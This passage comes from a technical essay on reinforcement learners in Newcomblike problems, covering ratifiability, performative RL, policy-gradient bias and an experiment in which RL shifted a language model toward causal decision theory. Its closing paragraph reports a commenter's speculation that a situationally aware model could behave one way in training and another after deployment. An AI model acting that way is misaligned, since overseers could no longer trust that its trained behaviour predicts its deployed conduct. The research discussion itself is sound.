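The first action is better by 1 under every policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take it, which earns −24. The optimal policy, with p = 0.505, earns about 0.5. No learner that satisfies the theorem's conditions can settle on this policy, even if the learner stops exploring, because the policy takes both actions and one is better than the other. A learner that settles on the first action accurately estimates the two action values as −24 and −25. Both estimates equal E[U | a, π], but the learner can't tell from either that another policy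 earns about 0.5.

Researchers have studied the same problem under the name "performative reinforcement learning". *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a performatively stable policy as one that is optimal in the environment it produces, which is essentially strong ratifiability. It also gives conditions under which repeated retraining leads to such a policy. An engineer deploys a policy, finds the best policy for the resulting environment, deploys that one, and so on. In Newcomb's problem, this leads to two-boxing after one round, whatever the first policy was.

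Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier work in this field aimed for stable policies, which can be worse than optimal ones by a constant amount. Their algorithm searches for the optimal policy instead. They prove that it succeeds when the environment responds smoothly to the policy and a bonus for randomising outweighs the strength of that response.

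### Death in Damascus

Every MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but some NDPs don't. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in the 1970s. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided which city to visit tomorrow, based on a prediction of what she will do. If they are in the same city, she dies.

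In the NDP version, Death predicts the policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. Survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, Damascus is worth 10(1 − p) and Aleppo is worth 10p. Under any policy that favours one city, the other city is better. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/2. It is also optimal, with a value of 5, whereas always going to the same city means certain death.

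An "ε-greedy" learner takes the action with the highest estimate except when it explores, which it does with probability ε. It can't converge here if it explores infinitely often, because by the main theorem its only possible limit is the even mixture, and it always gives one city probability 1 − ε. It keeps switching the city it favours. While it favours Damascus, Death is usually there too, and the rare trips to Aleppo make Aleppo look better. Once it favours Aleppo, Death is usually in Aleppo, and Damascus starts to look better. Over a long period the learner may visit each city half of the time, as the optimal policy does, but it survives much less often. With ε = 0.1 it survives 18% of the time, compared with 50% for the optimal policy, and its chance of survival goes to zero as exploration stops.

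A softmax learner can mix. To test whether it finds the right mixture, Bell and colleagues made the two cities unequal, so that meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Let x be the probability of going to Aleppo. Then

value of Aleppo = 5x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 5x

value of Damascus = 10x.

A policy that mixes the two is ratifiable only if these values are equal, which gives 10 − 5x = 10x and therefore x = 2/3. Always going to Damascus isn't ratifiable, because Aleppo would then be worth 10 and Damascus 0. Nor is always going to Aleppo, because Damascus would be worth 10 and Aleppo 5. The policy value is

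V = x(10 − 5x) + (1 − x)10x = 20x − 15x²,

which is also highest at x = 2/3, where it equals about 6.67.

A softmax learner with temperature τ chooses Aleppo twice as often as Damascus when Aleppo's estimate is higher by τ × ln 2, or about 0.69τ. For that ratio to hold as the temperature falls, the estimates must become nearly equal, and their random errors must become smaller than the temperature.

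In the simulations, the temperature at step n was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. That threshold lies between the 5 that an agent gets by always going to Aleppo and the 6.67 it gets from the ratifiable mixture. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of α, with values spaced 0.025 apart, and 510,000 for each value between 0.5 and 0.55, spaced 0.005 apart. The learner converged reliably when it cooled slowly enough.

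The success rate had a sharp bend at α = 0.5, which Bell and colleagues believe is real but do not explain. This may be because the error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), so the temperature falls faster than the error when α is above 0.5. A learner whose temperature falls quickly can also stop exploring too soon. If it dies in Damascus on its first few visits, it may never return and so settle on Aleppo, a policy that is only weakly ratifiable.

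### Mixtures that learners cannot reach

Some ratifiable mixtures are out of reach even for a softmax learner that cools slowly. Bell and colleagues constructed one such case, the Repellor Problem, which has three actions in a circle. The expected reward of action aᵢ is

π(aᵢ₊₁) + 8,788 × π(aᵢ) × (π(a₁) − 1/4)(π(a₂) − 1/4)(π(a₃) − 1/4)

where a₁ follows a₃, and the second term applies only if every action has a probability of at least 1/4. The only strongly ratifiable policy gives each action probability 1/3.

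Suppose a learner comes close to the mixture, with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The actions are then worth about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The most likely action has the highest value, so the learner makes it more likely and moves away from the mixture. In general, when all three probabilities are above about 0.327 and the highest exceeds the lowest by d, the second term gives the most likely action an advantage of at least 4d, which the first term can reduce by at most d.

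Bell and colleagues prove that the policy of such a learner almost surely never converges. They assume that the learner explores infinitely often, uses the same step size for all actions, and has a temperature that falls to zero. They also assume that the rewards are random enough that no two estimates are ever equal. The main theorem excludes every limit except the even mixture. The rest of the proof shows that near this mixture the differences between the estimates grow on average, so they can't all shrink to zero.

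The Repellor Problem is artificial, but a simple variant of rock-paper-scissors seems to cause the same difficulty. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Each non-drawn round is equally likely to be a win or a loss, so its average payoff is −4.5. An even mixture of the three moves has the fewest draws and earns −3 on average, while always making the same move produces only draws and earns 0. The even mixture is therefore the worst policy, but it is also the only strongly ratifiable one.

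The following table shows why a learner cycles. It gives the value of each move to an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01.

| The learner currently favours | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.05 | 0.94 | −9.90 |
| Paper | −9.90 | −0.05 | 0.94 |
| Scissors | 0.94 | −9.90 | −0.05 |

While the learner favours rock, its opponent does too, so the learner usually wins when it occasionally plays paper. The learner eventually switches to paper, but then its opponent also comes to favour paper, and scissors starts to win.

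Bell and colleagues simulated five runs of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01, and it kept oscillating with longer and longer periods. The periods should lengthen for a learner that keeps plain averages, because new rewards take longer to change the average of a longer record. Five runs of a softmax learner, with a temperature of 1/log t at step t, also showed no sign of convergence. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the policy of a slow-cooling softmax learner never converges in this game, but they couldn't prove it. They also believe that for an ε-greedy learner even the long-run share of each move fails to converge. In their introduction, they say the paper shows this kind of failure, but their later discussion supports it only with a diagram of the expected changes and the five runs.

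### How often a learner takes each action

The share of episodes in which a learner takes each action can converge even when its policy doesn't. Bell and colleagues prove three restrictions on these long-run shares for bandits with γ = 0. They assume that exploration dies out over time and that the learner almost always takes an action with the highest estimated value. The restrictions depend on what each action is worth to an agent that always takes it, which can be called the action's habitual value. In Newcomb's problem, the habitual value is 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing.

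Actions with a positive long-run share must all have the same habitual value. As exploration dies out, nearly every use of such an action comes from periods when the learner almost always takes it, so its average approaches its habitual value. If one of these actions had a lower habitual value than another, it would eventually stop having the highest average.

If several actions have a positive share, then whenever the learner habitually takes one of them, some other action must be at least as good. If this were false for one of the actions, the learner would have some chance of never leaving that action each time it returned to it, and would eventually stay with it permanently.

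An action can have a share of zero even though the learner explores it forever. Suppose nearly all of this exploration happens while the learner habitually takes one of the actions with a positive share. Then either the explored action looks no better than the usual one during at least one of these habits, or the explored action's own habitual value is lower.

In Death in Damascus, both cities have a habitual value of 0, so both may have a positive share. In the version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, Aleppo's habitual value is 5 and Damascus's is still 0. Because these values differ, an ε-greedy learner must go to one city almost all the time if the shares converge. That city must be Aleppo, which is better than Damascus both as an exception to a habit of going to Damascus and as a habit of its own. The learner therefore earns about 5, while the best policy earns 6.67.

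In Newcomb's problem, the restrictions allow either action to have a share of 1. A learner could therefore one-box almost all the time, even though its policy can't converge to one-boxing. It would still alternate between the two actions, as in the earlier Newcomb example, but would two-box only for short periods. Two-boxing yields a reward of about 15 when exploratory and about 5 when deliberate, so about one deliberate use for each exploratory one keeps its average reward near 10. Both kinds of use become rare as exploration declines.

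The first row of the table below describes the learner from that example. The other rows repeat the calculation for lower exploration rates, assuming that the counts follow their expected values and that the learner has one-boxed often enough early on.

| Exploration rate | Share of one-boxing | Estimate for either action | Value of two-boxing while the learner favours one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
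| 0.1 | 76% | 8.8 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 9.99 | 14.99 |

This gives some support to the online claim that reinforcement learners end up one-boxing, even when the predictor sees only the policy. At an exploration rate of 0.01, the learner earns about 9.9 per episode, close to the maximum of 10. But a learner that starts out two-boxing can keep two-boxing, and one whose estimates all update at the same speed will learn to two-box.

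### What the estimates mean if the policy never settles

When a learner's policy keeps changing, its estimates may not be accurate for any policy it has used. At an exploration rate of 0.01, the learner in the table values two-boxing at 9.9. Two-boxing is worth 14.9 while the learner favours one-boxing and 5.1 while it favours two-boxing. The estimate averages rewards from both periods, so it is a mixture conditional value, like the one from the pooled record earlier. It would equal the fixed-policy value only for a policy with p = 0.49, which the learner never follows. If the estimates became accurate for the current policy, the learner would stop one-boxing.

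Learners whose opponents are also learning have the same problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the value they learn as an average over changing opponent behaviour, which isn't the value of any fixed game. The correct values change as the opponents learn, so we can't expect the estimates to converge, even with infinite data. Many systems also learn from a replay buffer of past experience, which came from a combination of policies the players no longer use. A common remedy is to estimate a separate value for each combination of all the players' actions. This removes the averaging over opponents' actions, but the values still change as the players' policies do.

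A learner that never settles on a policy might still be stable on average. Suppose Death always goes to whichever city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. This NDP isn't continuous and has no ratifiable policy. But each day the agent could pick one of two policies at random, staying in Damascus with probability 0.5 under one and 0.49 under the other. Death then goes to each city on half of the days. If Death's movements stayed the same, always choosing one city would earn 5 on average. The agent earns 4.95, so it could gain almost nothing by acting differently.

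*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies such mixtures of policies, in which the environment responds to whichever policy the agent draws. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture's policies produce. When only the rewards depend on the policy, a suitable learning algorithm can get arbitrarily close to global stability, even if the environment changes abruptly. When the transitions also depend on the policy, Mandal gives an example in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

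A weaker property, local stability, is always achievable, with a remaining error that shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. Local stability weights each state by how often the agent's own policies visit it, so a mixture can be locally stable because the agent seldom reaches the states where a different policy would do better.

Stability doesn't guarantee a high reward either. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by 5 whatever policy the agent draws, so the only globally stable choice is always two-boxing, which earns 5. The learner that one-boxes 98% of the time earns almost twice as much, though it is far from stable.

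### Ratifiability and equilibrium in games

In a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the agent's own policy, a policy π is strongly ratifiable exactly when both players following π is a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the opponent may instead see the agent's policy and choose a best response to it. A ratifiable policy must then be a maximin strategy, which gives the agent the best guaranteed result. Bell and colleagues report that in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, some value-based learners find the optimal policy of playing each move with equal probability.

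An optimal policy corresponds to a different solution, that of a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The leader takes this response into account, just as V(π) includes the environment's response to the policy. A car manufacturer could be the leader and other drivers the followers. But game theory assumes that followers choose the best response, and drivers may not. People often reason badly about rare events such as crashes, and they have only a rough idea of a car's policy. An NDP can represent any response, rational or not.

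The convergence results also resemble older results about fictitious play, a model of learning in games that George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player assumes that the others will choose each action as often as they have in the past, and picks the best reply. If play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, much as a learner's policy can converge only to a ratifiable one. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge. It does converge in two-player zero-sum games and in nearly all games with two players and two actions each.

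A more general obstacle applies to "uncoupled" learning, in which each player's updates depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* cites a 2003 theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no dynamics in a broad uncoupled class lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A learner that sees only its own rewards has even less information than these players.

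### Is it rational to require ratifiability?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. The case for the requirement is that someone who makes an unratifiable choice then expects that another would have been better. Halpern reports that William Harper seemed to regard ratifiable acts as always appropriate. Harper was content for causal decision theory to give no advice when no act is ratifiable, because he considered such cases pathological. Skyrms held that ratifiable acts are appropriate only in some situations.

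Halpern rejects the general requirement. He sees nothing pathological about a penalty for randomising, since randomising takes mental effort, and an agent who faces such a penalty still has to act. He agrees with the philosopher James Joyce that the agent should take the best act according to CDT and accept any regret that follows.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) considers ratification as one of several attempts to make EDT and CDT agree. Critics have argued that the earlier attempts failed, and Khan extends Huttegger's more recent model of deliberation. Death in Damascus is a hard test for any such model because leaning towards one city gives an agent evidence that she should go to the other.

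One-boxers raise a different objection, that the ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem makes the agent poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a possible compromise, in which it may be rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing is irrational when the agent chooses. In an NDP, the disposition corresponds to the policy with the highest V(π), and the judgement about the act corresponds to q_π. A learner that stores only action values cannot make both judgements, because it has no estimate of what a disposition is worth.

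*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers another way to reconcile CDT with one-boxing. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may think she could be the simulation. One-boxing might then cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, which gives her a causal reason to one-box. An ordinary learner can't take this into account if its record contains only the rewards from real choices, because in each of those the opaque box was already full or empty when it chose.

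## Policy gradients and the term they leave out

The learners discussed so far store an estimate for each action and choose by comparing them. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly and doesn't have to store any action values. It estimates how the policy value V(π) would change if the policy changed slightly, then moves the policy in the direction that raises V(π). Engineers often train large language models this way, because these models already assign a probability to everything they might write.

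### Where action values enter

The policy needs adjustable parameters. For a choice between two actions, one parameter θ is enough if the first action has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The actions are equally likely when θ = 0, and p is about 0.9 when θ = 2.2. With more than two actions, the same idea gives the softmax policy.

In an ordinary bandit, V = Σ π(a) r(a). Write ∇ for the rate of change as θ increases. The rewards don't depend on θ, so

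∇V = Σ ∇π(a) r(a).

The learner can't calculate this sum, because it sees the reward for only one action at a time. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), so

∇V = Σ π(a) × r(a) ∇log π(a).

This is an average over the actions that the policy itself takes. The learner can therefore take one action, observe the reward r, and update

θ ← θ + α r ∇log π(a).

Ronald Williams introduced this rule, called REINFORCE, in 1992. With two actions, ∇log π(a) is 1 − p for the first and −p for the second, where p is the probability of the first. So the rarer an action is, the larger the update each time it is taken, which compensates for how seldom it occurs.

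With several states, an action also affects later rewards. The value of following the policy from state s is v_π(s) = Σ π(a | s) q_π(s,a), and its rate of change has two parts:

∇v_π(s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) q_π(s,a) + Σ π(a | s) ∇q_π(s,a).

In an MDP, the immediate reward and the transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so q_π(s,a) changes only because the values of later states change. The second part is therefore γ times the expected rate of change at the next state, which splits into two parts in the same way. Repeating this step collects one term for every state the agent passes through:

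∇V = E[ Σ γᵗ Σ ∇π(a | sₜ) q_π(sₜ,a) ]

where the outer sum runs over time steps t and the inner one over actions a. This is the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 1999. A change in the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the formula needs no separate term for that, because the action values at earlier states already include it.

The action values in the theorem are the quantity in Taylor's claim, E[U | a, π]. REINFORCE uses the observed return in their place, because the expected return following a given state and action is exactly q_π(s,a). A single return is a very noisy estimate, but it is unbiased and, unlike a running average, it comes entirely from the current policy.

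Most implementations reduce the noise by subtracting a "baseline" from the return, such as the average return in that state. This doesn't change the expected update if the baseline b is the same for every action, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and so Σ ∇π(a | s) b is zero.

Actor-critic methods reduce the noise in another way, by replacing the observed return with a stored estimate Q(s,a). Errors in the estimate, including those from stale data, then enter the update. In the earlier record of 1,000 Newcomb episodes, the pooled averages were 8.2 for one-boxing and 6.8 for two-boxing. An actor-critic learner that relied on those averages would at first make one-boxing more likely, while REINFORCE would make it less likely.

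### What is proved in fixed environments

For a long time, the standard guarantee was only that policy gradient methods reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may still be poor. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that several versions reach an optimal policy in a finite MDP if they have exact gradients and a separate parameter for every state-action pair. The table shows how many steps each version needs to bring the policy value within ε of the best possible, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

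| Method | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Gradient steps on the probabilities themselves | order of D²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| Softmax policy | converges, but with no stated rate |
| Softmax policy with a penalty for very small probabilities | order of D²S²A² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| Natural policy gradient | at most 2 / ((1 − γ)²ε) |

D is the largest ratio, across states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often training starts there. It is large if training rarely starts in a state that the optimal policy visits often. Agarwal and colleagues show that methods using only the gradient can't avoid depending on such a ratio, even if the gradients are exact. The natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it needs at most 2,000 steps, regardless of the number of states.

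The softmax policy is slow because its gradient is close to zero whenever the policy is nearly deterministic, even if it favours the wrong action. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the learner takes exact gradient steps with α = 1. The gradient is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. It takes about 13 steps for p to reach 0.5 from 0.1, but about 1,000 from 0.001. With sampled rewards, the learner may not try the better action at all during that time.

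### When the environment responds to the policy

The derivation assumed that rewards and transitions don't depend on θ. In a Newcomblike decision process they may, and the product rule then gives an additional term. For a bandit,

∇V = Σ ∇π(a) r(a, π) + Σ π(a) ∇r(a, π).

REINFORCE estimates the first sum. It leaves out the second, which describes how the environment responds to the change in the policy.

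In Newcomb's problem with 10 and 5 in the boxes, one-boxing earns 10p and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Per unit of p, the first sum is 10p − (10p + 5) = −5. Both rewards rise by 10 per unit of p, so the second sum is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10. The true slope is 10 − 5 = 5, which agrees with V = 5 + 5p. The learner should make one-boxing more likely, but REINFORCE makes it less likely.

The individual updates show how this happens. When p = 0.9, they average as follows.

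| Action | How often | Average reward | ∇log π(a) | Average change in θ per use (with α = 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.81 |
| Two-box | 0.1 | 14 | −0.9 | −12.6 | −1.26 |

The learner reinforces one-boxing nine times in ten, but the remaining updates, towards two-boxing, are 14 times as large. The average update is therefore −0.45, which favours two-boxing. Including the omitted term, +0.9, would change the average to +0.45, which favours one-boxing.

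The probability of an episode is the probability of the box's contents times the probability of the agent's action. A complete gradient would differentiate the logarithm of both factors. The learner can differentiate the second because it computes its own action probabilities, but differentiating the first requires knowing how the predictor uses p, so policy gradients leave that term out. In an MDP, the first factor doesn't depend on the policy, so omitting its term doesn't change the gradient.

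Unlike the learners with running averages, REINFORCE doesn't cycle in this problem. The expected change in θ is −5p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. With α = 0.01, p falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 530 episodes if the noise averages out, and the average reward falls from 9.5 to 5.5. REINFORCE gets less reward than the learner with plain averages because it uses only current data and so follows the fixed-policy values more closely.

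The omission isn't always harmful. Suppose the predictor responds only partly to the policy, so the probability of a full box rises by k for each unit of p. The omitted term is 10k and the true slope is 10k − 5. If k is below 1/2, REINFORCE moves in the right direction but overstates how steep the slope is. In Death in Damascus, where the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, the retained and omitted terms are both 10 − 20p. REINFORCE therefore follows a slope half as steep as the true one, but it still moves towards the best policy, p = 1/2. An ε-greedy learner can't settle there.

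When transitions also depend on the policy, the omitted term at each step is

Σ π(a | s) [ ∇R_π(s,a) + γ Σ ∇P_π(s′ | s,a) v_π(s′) ]

with the sums running over actions and next states. It covers changes in the immediate reward and changes in where each action leads. For the self-driving car, it would include other drivers' becoming more likely to cut in as the car becomes more careful.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

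Researchers outside decision theory encountered the same problem in prediction. A published forecast can change what it forecasts, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam. *Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that when repeated retraining no longer changes a model, the model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning*, which extended this idea to policies, gives an example with a single state and two actions. If the policy takes action a with probability x, then a earns 1/2 − εx and b earns 1/2 + εx, for some small positive ε. Action b is better whenever x is above 0, so the only stable policy is always to take b, which earns 1/2. The policy value is

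V = x(1/2 − εx) + (1 − x)(1/2 + εx) = 1/2 + εx − 2εx²

which is highest at x = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + ε/8. Taking a occasionally makes b more rewarding, and the learner's gradient omits this benefit.

The following table compares the slopes in this problem with those in three others. The dilemma between copies uses the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the copies randomise separately.

| Problem | Slope measured in | Retained | Omitted | True slope |
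|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | probability of one-boxing | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | probability of cooperating | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Death in Damascus at p = 0.4 | probability of Damascus | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Example above with ε = 0.2, at x = 0.25 | probability of a | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that ordinary gradient steps lead to a stable policy if the environment responds weakly enough and the objective includes a sufficiently strong penalty for concentrating on a few state-action pairs. The learner takes one step in the current environment, lets the environment respond, and then takes another. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) extend the result to several learners whose incentives are aligned in a certain sense. They show that at least one of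 the policy combinations the learners pass through is approximately stable.

The penalty these proofs require can be very large. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* also gives a sufficient condition for repeated retraining to converge. In a problem with ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, where only the rewards respond to the policy, with a sensitivity of 0.01, the condition requires a penalty weight of about 76,000. A policy chosen under that penalty would barely depend on the rewards. Because the condition isn't necessary, retraining may also converge with a much smaller penalty.

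Mandal connects stability to the gradient more directly, proving that a single policy is locally stable exactly when it is a stationary point of the environment it produces, with that environment held fixed. This definition leaves out how the environment would respond to an alternative policy. Chen and Huang instead define a stationary policy using the full gradient, which includes that response. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is stationary in Mandal's sense and always one-boxing is stationary in theirs. They point out that an optimal policy must be stationary in their sense, whereas stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality.

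### Estimating the missing term

The most direct way to include the environment's response is to try slightly different policies and compare their average rewards. Chen and Huang use this kind of estimate, which is called "zeroth-order". In Newcomb's problem, a learner could run p = 0.55 for a while and then p = 0.45. The policies earn 7.75 and 7.25 on average, a difference of 0.5 for a change of 0.1 in p, so the estimated slope is 5. The learner doesn't need to know anything about the predictor, but the predictor must have responded to each policy before the learner measures that policy's reward.

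The disadvantage is noise. The rewards in this example have a standard deviation of about 5.6, so the learner needs about 6,250 episodes of each policy to estimate the slope with a typical error of 1. A realistic policy has many parameters, so the learner must vary them in many directions.

Chen and Huang adapt the method to the constraint that action probabilities sum to 1. Their bonus for randomising makes the gradient grow without limit as any probability approaches zero, so their algorithm searches only among policies that give every action a minimum probability. They prove that nearly stationary policies satisfy this restriction anyway.

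The bonus changes which policy the learner settles on. Suppose the bonus in Newcomb's problem is 5 times the policy's entropy, a standard measure of randomness. The full gradient leads to a policy that one-boxes with probability 0.73 and earns 8.7 before the bonus. The ordinary gradient leads to one that one-boxes with probability 0.27 and earns 6.3. The full gradient's policy is much better, but it is optimal only when the bonus is counted, since always one-boxing would earn 10.

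Other methods calculate the environment's response instead of measuring it through whole policies. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the policy gradient theorem for environments that respond to the policy. They base an algorithm, PePG, on this theorem and describe it as the first policy gradient algorithm designed to account for this response. According to Mandal, both PePG and Chen and Huang's method need regularity conditions, such as a softmax policy or a sufficiently strong bonus, to reach an optimal policy.

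*Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) considers an organisation that decides how to treat people based on information they submit. People can change what they submit once they know the policy. The gradient again has two parts, one through the policy and one through the distribution of submitted information. The second part is hard to estimate because a practical policy can have many parameters. The paper proposes a way to estimate it without assuming a particular formula for how people respond.

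When the environment consists of other learners, their response to the agent can sometimes be treated as an ordinary consequence of its actions. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) train an agent over many consecutive episodes while the other players update their policies. The agent's actions then affect what the other players learn, and therefore its own later rewards. If the other players' learning rules stay fixed, the agent faces a single long decision problem whose rules don't depend on its policy, and the standard theorem applies.

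The other players usually learn from a batch of parallel episodes. An action in one episode influences their next update, which then affects the agent in every episode of the batch. Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit each action with the average later reward across the batch. A method that counts only rewards from the action's own episode misses most of the action's effect on the other players. Agents trained with the corrected gradient learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, where independent learners usually fail to.

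This approach covers only responses to the agent's visible actions. A predictor who reads the agent's policy before the first episode isn't responding to any action, so the agent's rewards over a longer period still wouldn't reveal the missing term.

### Training a language model against itself

In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported an experiment on whether this kind of training changes the opinions of a language model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, about decision theory. The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance of itself. In one, two stallholders decide whether to hold their prices or cut them. In another, the model writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperation. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated,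 it lost 1 point and the defector gained 2 in some prompts and 10 in others.

At each training step, the model produced 16 answers to every prompt. The experimenters scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15. They then reinforced each answer in proportion to its score minus the group's average. This is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that uses the group's average as its baseline. Training ran for 70 steps, until the model's behaviour converged.

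Defectors can never score below the group's average. Suppose k of n answers cooperate and the payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each defector meets k cooperators and collects 2k points in total. Each cooperator meets k − 1 other cooperators and n − k defectors, so it collects (k − 1) − (n − k). The difference is

2k − (k − 1) + (n − k) = n + 1

whatever k is. With 16 answers, a defector collects 17 more points over its 15 games, or about 1.13 more per game. For example, if 12 of the 16 cooperate, cooperators average 0.47, defectors average 1.6, and the group averages 0.75. If all 16 choose the same action, every score equals the average and the model doesn't change.

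All 16 answers come from the same model, so its probability of cooperating is the same for the whole group. Comparing answers within the group measures only the gain from defecting while that probability stays fixed, not how much more the group would earn if the model cooperated more often. The average reward therefore fell as training continued. One commenter considered this a catastrophic failure of the training algorithm. Others replied that theory predicts it, because the algorithm improves the policy against fixed opponents, and the trained model would outscore the original against the same opponents.

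The model's reasoning changed along with its choices. In the published answers to the stallholder prompt, it held its price at steps 1 and 35, arguing that its copy would reason identically. At step 70, it slashed the price because slashing earns more whatever the other stallholder does.

The experimenters then asked the model which decision theory is correct, without mentioning a dilemma. Across 1,000 samples, its answer was CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. They also used DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory on which 130 answers can be classified as agreeing with EDT, CDT, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from neither to CDT only. Only 3 of the 24 concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, while 7 involved a predictor, so the change extended beyond the situation the model was trained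 on.

The shift was less of a move away from EDT than these benchmark figures suggest. When the untrained model rejected CDT, it mostly preferred functional decision theory or related views, on which an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of every copy of its reasoning. The trained model's opinions also depended on the wording of the question. Asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, the model answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where one-boxing is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training.

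The experimenters claim only to have shown that such an effect is possible. They chose a very simple setting in which the effect would be easy to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to train models on dilemmas that resemble it so closely. In more general training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though there may be far more of that training. They have no good estimate of the effect's size there, and they think training for other views might easily override it.

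The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation for the model's change of opinion. Several prompts included a statement that its choice had no causal effect on the other instance's choice. That wording may have led the model to use CDT's arguments, and training may then have reinforced the answers that used them. A commenter similarly suggested that the model may associate CDT with defection. On either account, the model learned to defect because of the omitted term, but its change of opinion came from what it had already learned about decision theory.

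### Will models that seek reward follow CDT?

In a 2026 Redwood Research post, Alex Mallen argues that reward-seeking AI systems will follow causal decision theory (CDT). As commenters summarise the argument, reinforcement learning rewards the behaviour that CDT recommends, so a model that has come to seek reward on its current task is likely to behave as CDT recommends in general.

The policy gradient calculation supports the first step, at least for copies that randomise separately and for predictors who respond only to the policy. Bell and colleagues similarly conclude that learners that store action values can settle only on ratifiable policies. But the first step isn't true of all reinforcement learning. If the copies share their random numbers, cooperating earns a higher average reward and the same algorithm learns to cooperate. One commenter on the Kimi experiment claimed that PPO,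 a widely used policy gradient method, produces EDT agents, citing Oesterheld's work on overseers. Another replied that Oesterheld's result depends on an overseer who calculates the reward from her own beliefs. The two then agreed that PPO leads to CDT behaviour when the rewards come directly from the payoff table.

A commenter on Mallen's post raised a different objection. Suppose a learner plays against several partial copies that resemble it to varying degrees, and cooperates with the closest ones. It will earn the most reward in the games where it cooperates. The commenter suggested that training without a baseline would therefore encourage cooperation, and that a baseline would remove this effect and might introduce a bias.

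This objection fails for the expected update, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the action doesn't change that update. In the Newcomb example with p = 0.9, subtracting the average reward of 9.5 changes the contributions from +0.81 and −1.26 to −0.045 and −0.405, but the total is still −0.45. The same is true in each of the games with partial copies. High rewards in one game encourage cooperation there only if cooperating earns more than defecting. Training without a baseline is noisier, so a learner might become fixed on cooperation by chance, but it might equally become fixed on defection.

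The second step is harder to defend, because when a learner's actions give no evidence about its environment, training rewards CDT and EDT equally if the agent knows its own policy. The same commenter pointed out that a model aware of its situation could follow functional decision theory throughout. It could reason that its actions give no evidence about the environment during training but will give such evidence after deployment. Its behaviour in training would then be a poor predictor of its later behaviour.

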